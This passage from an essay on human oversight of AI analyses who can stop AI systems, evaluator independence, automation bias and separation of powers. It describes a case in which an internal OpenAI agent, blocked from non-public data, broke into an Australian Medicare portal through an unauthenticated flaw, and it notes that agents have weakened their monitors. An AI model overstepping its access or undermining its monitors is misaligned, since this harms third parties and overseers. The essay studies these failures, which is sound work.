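The episode is a fairly good test of who can stop an AI system. The government had legal authority but never acted on the model directly. It depended on Anthropic, whose staff had the technical means to stop the model but, by the company's account, saw no good reason to. The letter worked because users could reach the model only through services that Anthropic could close, and because Anthropic obeyed an order it disagreed with. The order was about foreigners, but it cut off Americans too. Allied governments that relied on Mythos for security work also lost access, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

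In Mann's terms, the decision was close to despotic because the department skipped the usual consultation, but the government had to carry it out through a private company's infrastructure. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* argues that infrastructural power can serve despotic ends but also gives companies and citizens ways to contest what the state does. Both points apply here, since Anthropic lost its models in an evening, then spent two weeks negotiating with a government that needed its cooperation.

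The test leaves out the hardest cases. Anthropic was a known company with an address and complied at once, and nothing suggests that the model tried to avoid being switched off. A letter would have been much less effective against a company that hid copies of its model abroad.

### Evaluators who depend on the companies they test

An authority that can stop a system still has to know when to stop it. Anthropic complained that the Commerce letter gave no details of the security concern. That concern was based on a finding by Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon was probably well placed to find a flaw, but a government that relies on such a source will learn mainly about the flaws the source looks for and chooses to report.

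As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised the government's testers earlier access to new models, a significant amount of computing power and help from its technical staff. This should improve the tests, but it would also make the testers depend on the company's computers and employees to examine its models.

Adan and colleagues separate two kinds of authority over such tests. *Design authority* is control over what to test and how. *Infrastructure authority* is control over the computers, data, money and model access that the tests require. The researchers examined twelve African evaluation projects and the roles of all ten institutes that took part in three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes.

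In one joint test of AI agents in 2025, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and phishing, translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili, and co-authored the report. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the work, and no document shows Kenya running a model. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, ran tests that others had designed. Across the African projects, evaluators who had authority over test design but not over infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence.

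Part of that finding follows from the definitions, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as a condition of independence. The study also relies on published documents, so Kenya may have run models without anyone recording it. The joint tests are more informative. Most of the institutes involved were in rich countries, yet those that led each exercise also ran the models, so the division of labour doesn't simply result from African institutions having less money.

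Dependence can affect findings even without censorship. Adan and colleagues cite the researcher Meredith Whittaker's argument that people who need a company's equipment for their next project have a reason to avoid results that would upset it. Marciniak adds that academics without large computers may be unable to check claims about the most advanced models. When METR assessed Anthropic's research, it could reach its own conclusions but couldn't show the public everything they rested on, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence from the assessment.

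The US government's dependence is less one-sided than Kenya's. The government needs Anthropic's models for its tests, but it could reimpose the export controls if Anthropic broke its promises. Officials can therefore bargain for better access, while an institute with no authority over any supplier can only request it.

### Open-weight models and substitutes

A chokepoint gives control only over people who cannot get around it. An *open-weight* model is one whose trained parameters anybody can download. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that nobody can recall such a model after its release and that users can remove its safeguards with further training. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's parameters on the Tuesday, Friday's letter could have shut down its service but not the copies that people had already downloaded.

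Each copy of an open-weight model still needs a computer, but a single server can be enough. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. A server with eight processors, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, has 1,128 gigabytes in total, so it could just about run the model. No government could keep track of every such server. But one server can't support thousands of busy agents, and running that many still requires buying or renting a lot of equipment. Open weights therefore weaken control over single copies much more than control over large fleets of agents.

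Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly concludes that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The International Center for Law and Economics warns against overrating chips and draws attention to controls where people use AI, such as cloud services, identity checks and monitoring tools. That is good advice for rented models, but people who download a model to their own machine can bypass most of those controls.

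Using a chokepoint also encourages people to look for substitutes. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), an industry source warned that foreign customers would be slower to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off. Some European lawmakers called the June order proof that the EU needed its own AI. An article in Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will build on open models in any case, and that restricting American models would send them to Chinese ones.

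This objection is strong for models but weak further up the supply chain. Customers can change models in days or weeks, but nobody can build a competitor to ASML in that time. Substitutes may also fail together. Suppose each of two model companies has a 2 per cent chance of cutting off a customer in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 per cent. If both companies run on one cloud that has a 1 per cent chance of cutting them off, the chance of losing both is at least 1 per cent, or 25 times the chance if the risks were independent.

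### Whether the holder of the switch is a new master

Sparrow's worry about a friendly superintelligence also applies to people who control AI. An authority that can disable everybody's AI can interfere with everybody who relies on AI, and on Pettit's view it dominates them even if it never interferes. A chokepoint that protects people from machines may therefore allow whoever controls it to dominate them.

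According to Marciniak, private control over a service threatens people's rights most when the service is important, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get an effective review. The same criteria apply to government control. In June, many people considered the models important but could replace them fairly easily with Anthropic's older models or a competitor's. The decision was opaque. Anthropic could have gone to court, but a lawsuit might well have lasted longer than the 19 days the models were unavailable.

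The rules that followed were no clearer. A June 2 executive order set up a voluntary framework for companies to show the government their most advanced models before release. Just Security notes that the order disclaims any mandatory licensing, which the administration could not lawfully have created without authority from Congress. But OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the Center for American Progress considers the framework voluntary in name only. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI…* (Conner, 2026) reported that the administration still hadn't published the framework, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

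Few of the critics want to abolish the switch. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days before the letter arrived that government should be able to block dangerous models, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a procedure. Republican theorists could accept a switch on those terms, because they do not count a power as domination if others can contest and correct it.

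Dividing the switch among several authorities would also help. Suppose a regulator, a court and a parliamentary committee each vote on whether to stop a system. Each votes to stop it in 90 per cent of real emergencies, and in 10 per cent of cases where there is no good reason. If their errors are independent, the voting rule matters a great deal:

| Votes needed to stop the system | Real emergencies stopped | Groundless stops |
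|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 27.1% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.1% |

Requiring two votes prevents most abuse and loses little protection. Real authorities would do worse, because they would hear much of the same evidence and might share political loyalties. Votes also take time, so one official might need the power to order a short pause, which would lapse unless a second authority confirmed it. These safeguards don't help if a single company operates the switch and refuses to use it, or uses it for its own reasons.

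### The hospital group's suppliers of AI

The hospital group's 40 agents depend on one model company and one cloud provider. Suppose the model company has to withdraw its newest model on a Friday evening and moves the agents to an older one. Ordering continues, so the hospitals may not notice. If the manager is away until Monday, the agents will place 4,000 orders over the weekend using a model that nobody at the group has tested with their current instructions. The older model might apply the phrase "slow to reply" more strictly to suppliers, or it might ignore the phrase.

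If the model company rents agents to suppliers as well as hospitals, it may also be able to see from its records the highest price a hospital will pay and the lowest price a supplier will accept. This is the panopticon effect on a small scale. A contract could forbid the company to use one customer's records for another's benefit. The group would need some of those records to find out why the glove orders stopped. If the company deletes them after 30 days and the glove maker complains after six weeks, the evidence from the first days will be gone.

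No buyer or supplier can stop the market that their agents form together, but if most of those agents run on three clouds, the three companies that own them could halt most of it, and so could a government with authority over all three. They would find it much harder to make the market fairer. For example, if some agents expect a reply within the hour, a cloud company can turn them off, but it can't easily make them count working hours instead.

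A second model company would protect the hospital group better if it used a different cloud from the first. The group could also run an open-weight model on its own server. It could then keep the same version for as long as it liked and repeat last year's tests on it without asking anyone's permission. But it would need staff to maintain the server, and its agents would probably be less capable than those using the newest rented models. A health regulator that wanted to stop the agents could no longer do so by writing to the model company, and would have to deal with the hospital group directly.

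## What human oversight requires under each concept of power

A health regulator that writes to the hospital group about its purchasing agents is trying to oversee them, and so is the manager with 60 orders on the screen. To do this, both need power over the agents. In Brey's terms, the manager can control the agents' behaviour by changing their instructions, or control their situation by cutting their spending limits.

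It can be hard to tell whether a manager controls the agents. A manager who has stopped no agents all year may be in full control of well-behaved agents, or may have no idea what the agents are doing. The directors could find out by suspending one agent without warning and timing how long its orders take to stop.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. On their definition, an overseer is effective if and only if the person meets four conditions:

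- *Causal power* is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access* is enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it.
- *Self-control* is the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it through.
- *Fitting intentions* are intentions that suit the role, above all the intention to reduce the risk.

An overseer lacks causal power if they have only what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a broken stop button or a right to object in an office that ignores objections. An unattractive option is still a real one, so the hospital's directors have causal power over the agents even though using it might empty the storerooms.

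Self-control can fail through boredom, as when someone watches a fleet of self-driving cars for weeks, nothing happens, and their mind wanders. Intentions can fail when a person's duties conflict, as when a personnel manager has to make hiring fair but also invite only the candidates who look best on paper. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the same four conditions to designing overseers' work, and suggests that people are more likely to have the right intentions if they find the work satisfying.

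Sterz and colleagues argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. If a company puts someone in charge without the necessary power or knowledge, that person is therefore neither an effective overseer nor to blame. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people overseeing a drone felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, if they had been given no meaningful choice. This result is evidence of how people see their role, but it doesn't show what they could have prevented.

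The definition concerns individual overseers. Two people can share responsibility under it, but Sterz and colleagues leave out group responsibility for simplicity. The definition also includes little about where an overseer's intentions come from. A manager who has learned from the agents' summaries to value quick replies may still meet all four conditions, even though the agents supplied the standard the manager uses to oversee them.

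### Control without someone at the button

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different account in a 2018 paper on *meaningful human control*. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which many people wanted a human to approve every attack. Approval alone may give a person little control, since a soldier might have only two seconds and a blurred picture with which to decide.

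Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its situation. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own responsibility for its effects.

The purchasing agents tracked one of the hospital group's reasons, avoiding late deliveries, but missed others, such as keeping a reliable small supplier. They also missed the fact that the glove maker is closed at night. Tracing is doubtful too, because although the directors chose to use the agents, they may never have realised that several harmless-looking notes could together cut off a firm. Putting a director's name on a form would not fix that, because the director would also have to learn how the agents work.

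This account suits fast systems because it allows control without constant supervision. But tracking is hard to verify, since a system may respond to the right reasons in every test and then fail to in a real case. It is also unclear whose reasons count when a network has several owners. Even if each hospital's agents track that hospital's reasons perfectly, the market they form may not track anyone's.

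### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that make high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess borrowers, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As circumstances require, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

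Most of this list corresponds to the four conditions. The rights to override and stop a system involve causal power and self-control, and the requirements about understanding and interpretation involve epistemic access. Little in the list corresponds to fitting intentions, because the law regulates what people do more than what they intend. Sterz and colleagues also criticize the list for being uneven, since it pairs a specific stop button with a vague duty to make the system understandable, and for omitting any mention of understanding the system's inputs. That omission would matter to the hospital group, whose agents went wrong because one of their inputs, the shared record, counted reply times through the night.

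Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to December 2, 2027 for a list of uses that includes hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Buying gloves is not on the list, so the hospital group could probably use its agents without complying with Article 14 at all.

### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

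A right to override a system helps only if people notice when the system is wrong. In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task with several dials to monitor. Some also had a computer aid that alerted them when something needed attention. The aid gave no alert during six events, and the students who had it missed 41 per cent of them. Students with only the dials missed 3 per cent. The aid also gave some wrong instructions, which students followed 65 per cent of the time, although the dials showed that the instructions were wrong.

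Expertise only partly protects people from following an AI system's mistakes. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct grade about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced 46 per cent.

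Rare faults are harder to find. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered pictures for a tool missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the pictures did.

At a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania, a technical fault made a program show staff some wrong risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's permission to depart from it. Staff could compare the score with what they had heard from the caller.

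But the students had their dials and still followed the aid, so independent information isn't enough if people stop looking at it. Sterz and colleagues point out that this can be a rational use of attention when a system is nearly always right. The remedies they discuss include training people on deliberate errors and having them reach their own view before they see the system's. They also warn that making overseers explain every override may discourage them from overriding anything. The underlying difficulty is that organisations often buy such a system because they expect it to outperform their experts, and then ask the same experts to correct it.

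### Sixty orders out of 2,000

Suppose 20 of the hospital group's 2,000 daily orders have a wrong price or quantity. If the manager picks 60 orders at random, the sample will contain an average of 0.6 faulty orders (3 per cent of 20), and on more than half of all days it will contain none. People in the search experiment missed 30 per cent of the tools when tools were as rare as these faulty orders, at one in a hundred. If the manager misses the same share, the review will catch 0.42 faulty orders a day, or about three of the 140 each week.

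A random review is still a good way to measure how often the agents make errors. Over 30 days the manager would review 1,800 orders, about 18 of them faulty. If the agents' error rate doubled, about 36 would be faulty, and even a manager who overlooked some would probably notice the change.

To catch more faults, the group could use a program to choose which orders the manager sees. Suppose the program flags 80 per cent of faulty orders and 2 per cent of sound ones. It would flag 16 faulty orders and about 40 sound ones each day, and the manager could look at all 56. More than a quarter of them would be faulty, which should make it easier for the manager to stay alert. But if the program flagged 5 per cent of sound orders, the manager would receive about 115 orders a day and have to skip nearly half.

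Sterz and colleagues describe a related method, in which a program proposes a set of answers that very probably includes the right one. If the set contains only one answer, the program acts on it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, this produces more accurate decisions than letting the person choose any answer.

The manager now has to trust the checking program, since the four faulty orders it misses each day will almost never reach the screen. That means trusting whoever decided what counts as a fault and everybody who can change the program's settings. If the program uses the same model as the agents, it also means trusting the model company, because a model may not recognise its own mistakes. AI agents have sometimes weakened the systems meant to monitor them, so the purchasing agents should not have access to the checking program's settings.

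The group can test the program by slipping ten faulty orders a day into the queue and cancelling them before they reach a supplier. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons onto X-ray pictures of luggage. After ten days, the group would have results for 100 planted orders, and a fall from 80 flagged to 50 would be unmistakable. However, people can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of.

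A simple comparison of supplier lists would have shown that the glove orders had stopped, which no review of orders could have done. If eight of the group's 400 suppliers have gone from weekly orders to none for a month, the manager could ring all eight in a morning.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

One real case for testing these ideas involves a system that nobody outside its maker knew was running. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that an Australian minister released in November.

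Between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian eastern time on June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, which runs the portal, had left a flaw that let the agent give the server instructions without a password. The agent retrieved both public and non-public data.

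This happened "during internal training and evaluation", according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) adds that the model lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or deleted anything, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave a similar but more cautious assurance, quoted in SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026) reports that the company's models accessed four agencies in June.

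OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On September 10, it emailed Services Australia at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message the next afternoon during a daily inbox check and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reported that OpenAI conceded it had botched its handling of the incident when its strategy chief appeared before Australian lawmakers in October.

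OpenAI was in the best position to know, because it had records of what the agent did. It was late morning at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters when the breach happened, so the delay wasn't due to people being asleep. Services Australia's server may have recorded the intrusion too, but its staff would have needed a reason to look.

Either organisation could have prevented it, OpenAI by restricting the agent's access to the internet or Services Australia by fixing the flaw, but neither had what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access at the time. OpenAI knew about the flaw from August 12 at the latest but couldn't repair it. Services Australia, which could, didn't know about it until the email arrived at least 29 days later.

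Services Australia's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* promises that a human makes the final decision whenever the agency uses AI to help with its work. That promise can't cover AI that someone else runs. The EU's law might not have helped either, because it generally exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Lawyers could disagree about whether a training run that ends up on a government website is such a test.

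### What each concept brings out

On the hierarchical view, OpenAI was in command and is accountable for what its agent did. The best time to intervene was after the agent's first failure. If OpenAI had required its agents to stop and ask a person whenever they couldn't get non-public data, somebody might have intervened before the agent tried the second site. But a company with billions of runs to supervise would have to enforce such a rule automatically, and people could answer only a tiny share of the questions.

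The theory of power-seeking explains why the agent kept going. Non-public data would help almost anyone researching medical spending, so an overseer could have predicted from the task alone that the agent had a reason to get it. If training rewarded agents for complete answers regardless of how they got them, it could even have taught them to break in. Overseers would then have to examine how answers were scored in training as well as the agent itself.

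An account of distributed power covers the links that made the breach possible and let it go unreported, including the flaw in the portal, the agent's internet connection, the late review of old runs and the inbox that staff checked once a day. Some of these are cheap to fix, and a direct telephone number for AI companies would help with the last. But listing the causes together can make them look equally important. The email waited about 36 hours in the inbox, less than 2 per cent of the 83 days that had passed since the breach.

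Under a structural concept of power, oversight requires examining who had a reason to look for the breach and report it. OpenAI ran the agent, but it also decided when to search its records and when to write to Australia, and it had a reputation to protect. Other AI companies are in much the same position, so replacing the people at OpenAI would not change these incentives, but a legal deadline for reporting would. Information Age reports that the affair has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

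The infrastructural view focuses on the computers and connections that the agent needed. OpenAI could have routed all its training agents through a gateway that let them read web pages but blocked attempts to run commands on other people's servers. Australia controlled no such chokepoint and could only take its own portal offline. The United States had shown a week earlier that it could force a company to withdraw its models, but a government can't order a halt to a training run it doesn't know about.

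| Concept of power | What to watch | Whom to hold answerable | Where to intervene | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Decisions, and who approved them | The person or company in command | Instructions, approvals and the stop button | There are too many decisions to review |
| Power-seeking | What extra access, money or freedom would help with the task | Whoever sets the task and the rewards | Goals, permissions and training | It misses harm from which no agent gains |
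| Distributed | Shared records, tools and messages | Whoever can change each link | The faulty link | Tracing is slow, and people blame one another |
| Structural | Incentives, and whether people could still do the work | Lawmakers, and those who gain most from the arrangement | Laws, contracts and staffing | Change takes years, and rivals undercut those who go first |
| Infrastructural | Who can cut off whom, and what substitutes exist | Owners of chokepoints, and governments with authority over them | Computers, networks and access to models | Users find a way around, or the holder of the switch abuses it |

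During the breach, a gateway could have blocked the agent's command within a second. A better inbox would have saved a day or two, and a reporting law would have saved weeks, but only if parliament had passed it beforehand.

But the advice sometimes conflicts. An overseer who wants to stop systems quickly will prefer that they all run on one cloud, while an overseer who worries about domination will want them spread across several. Under the hierarchical view, a single person should be in charge, which makes it easy to assign blame, but that person may have no authority over the links that cause the trouble.

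### Safety that comes from limited ability

A system can go for a long time without causing a disaster even if nobody oversees it well. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against people's intentions was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

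The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers' own examination was fairly light. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but when a company has a veto, readers will always wonder whether it blocked other reviews.

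The models' record up to July may show that they had little power-to, rather than that anyone had much power over them. If a toddler has never left the garden, that tells us little about whether the gate is locked. Such a record is reassuring only until the next large improvement in ability. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after METR had received much more access, agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

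The hospital group could make the same mistake. Its agents may never have deleted a supplier from the register simply because they cannot. If an update gave them that ability, the risk would rise even though the manager's reviews were as thorough as before.

The researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks much of the talk about auditing AI companies is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control. Models may score well on tests of good behaviour because their training taught them to pass those tests. An auditor can verify the hospital group's claim that its checking program flags 80 per cent of planted faults, because anybody with access to the queue could repeat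 the test. A claim that the risk of catastrophe is low is much harder to check, and more depends on it.

### Separated powers

Anthropic wrote the risk report, ran the monitoring it described and could have suppressed the review. OpenAI trained the agent that broke into the Medicare portal, kept the records, investigated the breach and chose when to report it. Constitutions are usually designed to prevent this concentration of power. *The Digital Gorilla* borrows from them and proposes dividing authority over AI among many institutions, as a federal state does, with permanent checks and balances among four actors: people, the state, enterprises and AI systems. It tracks how five kinds of power (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical) move among these actors.

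Timing is part of the case for this. *The Digital Gorilla* argues that regulators tend to focus on AI that is already in use, after companies have made design choices that are hard to undo. The Medicare breach supports the point because it happened before the model had any customers.

Counting AI as one of the balancing actors is the weakest part of the proposal. James Madison argued in 1788 that a branch of government will resist the others only if its members have both the means and a personal motive. Judges care about the standing of their courts, and legislators want to keep their seats. Nobody knows whether AI systems have comparable motives, and relying on such motives would be reckless even if they did. Enterprises also own most AI systems, so AI and enterprises may turn out to be one actor instead of two of the four. A company could retrain an AI system that checks its work if that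 system runs on the company's own servers.

Separating functions among people and organisations looks more promising. If companies had to report a breach within three days of recording it, Services Australia would have heard from OpenAI by August 15, 26 days earlier than it did. An outside body with its own copy of the records could also have shortened the 54 days before that, when OpenAI apparently hadn't yet noticed the breach.

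Such a body would be expensive and hard to keep independent. Its staff could not read billions of runs themselves, so they would need AI and a lot of computing power. If an AI company supplied both, the staff would be in the same position as the evaluators Adan and colleagues studied. The records would also contain trade secrets, so a permanent inspector would constantly have to negotiate redactions like those in METR's assessment of Anthropic's research.

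National borders also make oversight harder. *The Digital Gorilla* assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy, and leaves other kinds of state for a separate inquiry. Even among democracies, people in one country have no vote in another, so Australians have no say in how powers are balanced in Washington. Australia did have some leverage over OpenAI, partly because AI companies want to build data centres there. A poorer country with little land or electricity to offer might have received the same email but not a visit.

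The hospital group could separate powers much more cheaply. One person would write the agents' rules. A second would test the agents with a checking program from a different model company and report directly to the directors. A third would hear suppliers' complaints and could restore a firm's orders for 30 days during an investigation. The glove maker could then have called that person in the first week. If the three disagreed, the directors would have to decide, which would require them to know much more about the agents than they did when the group rented them.
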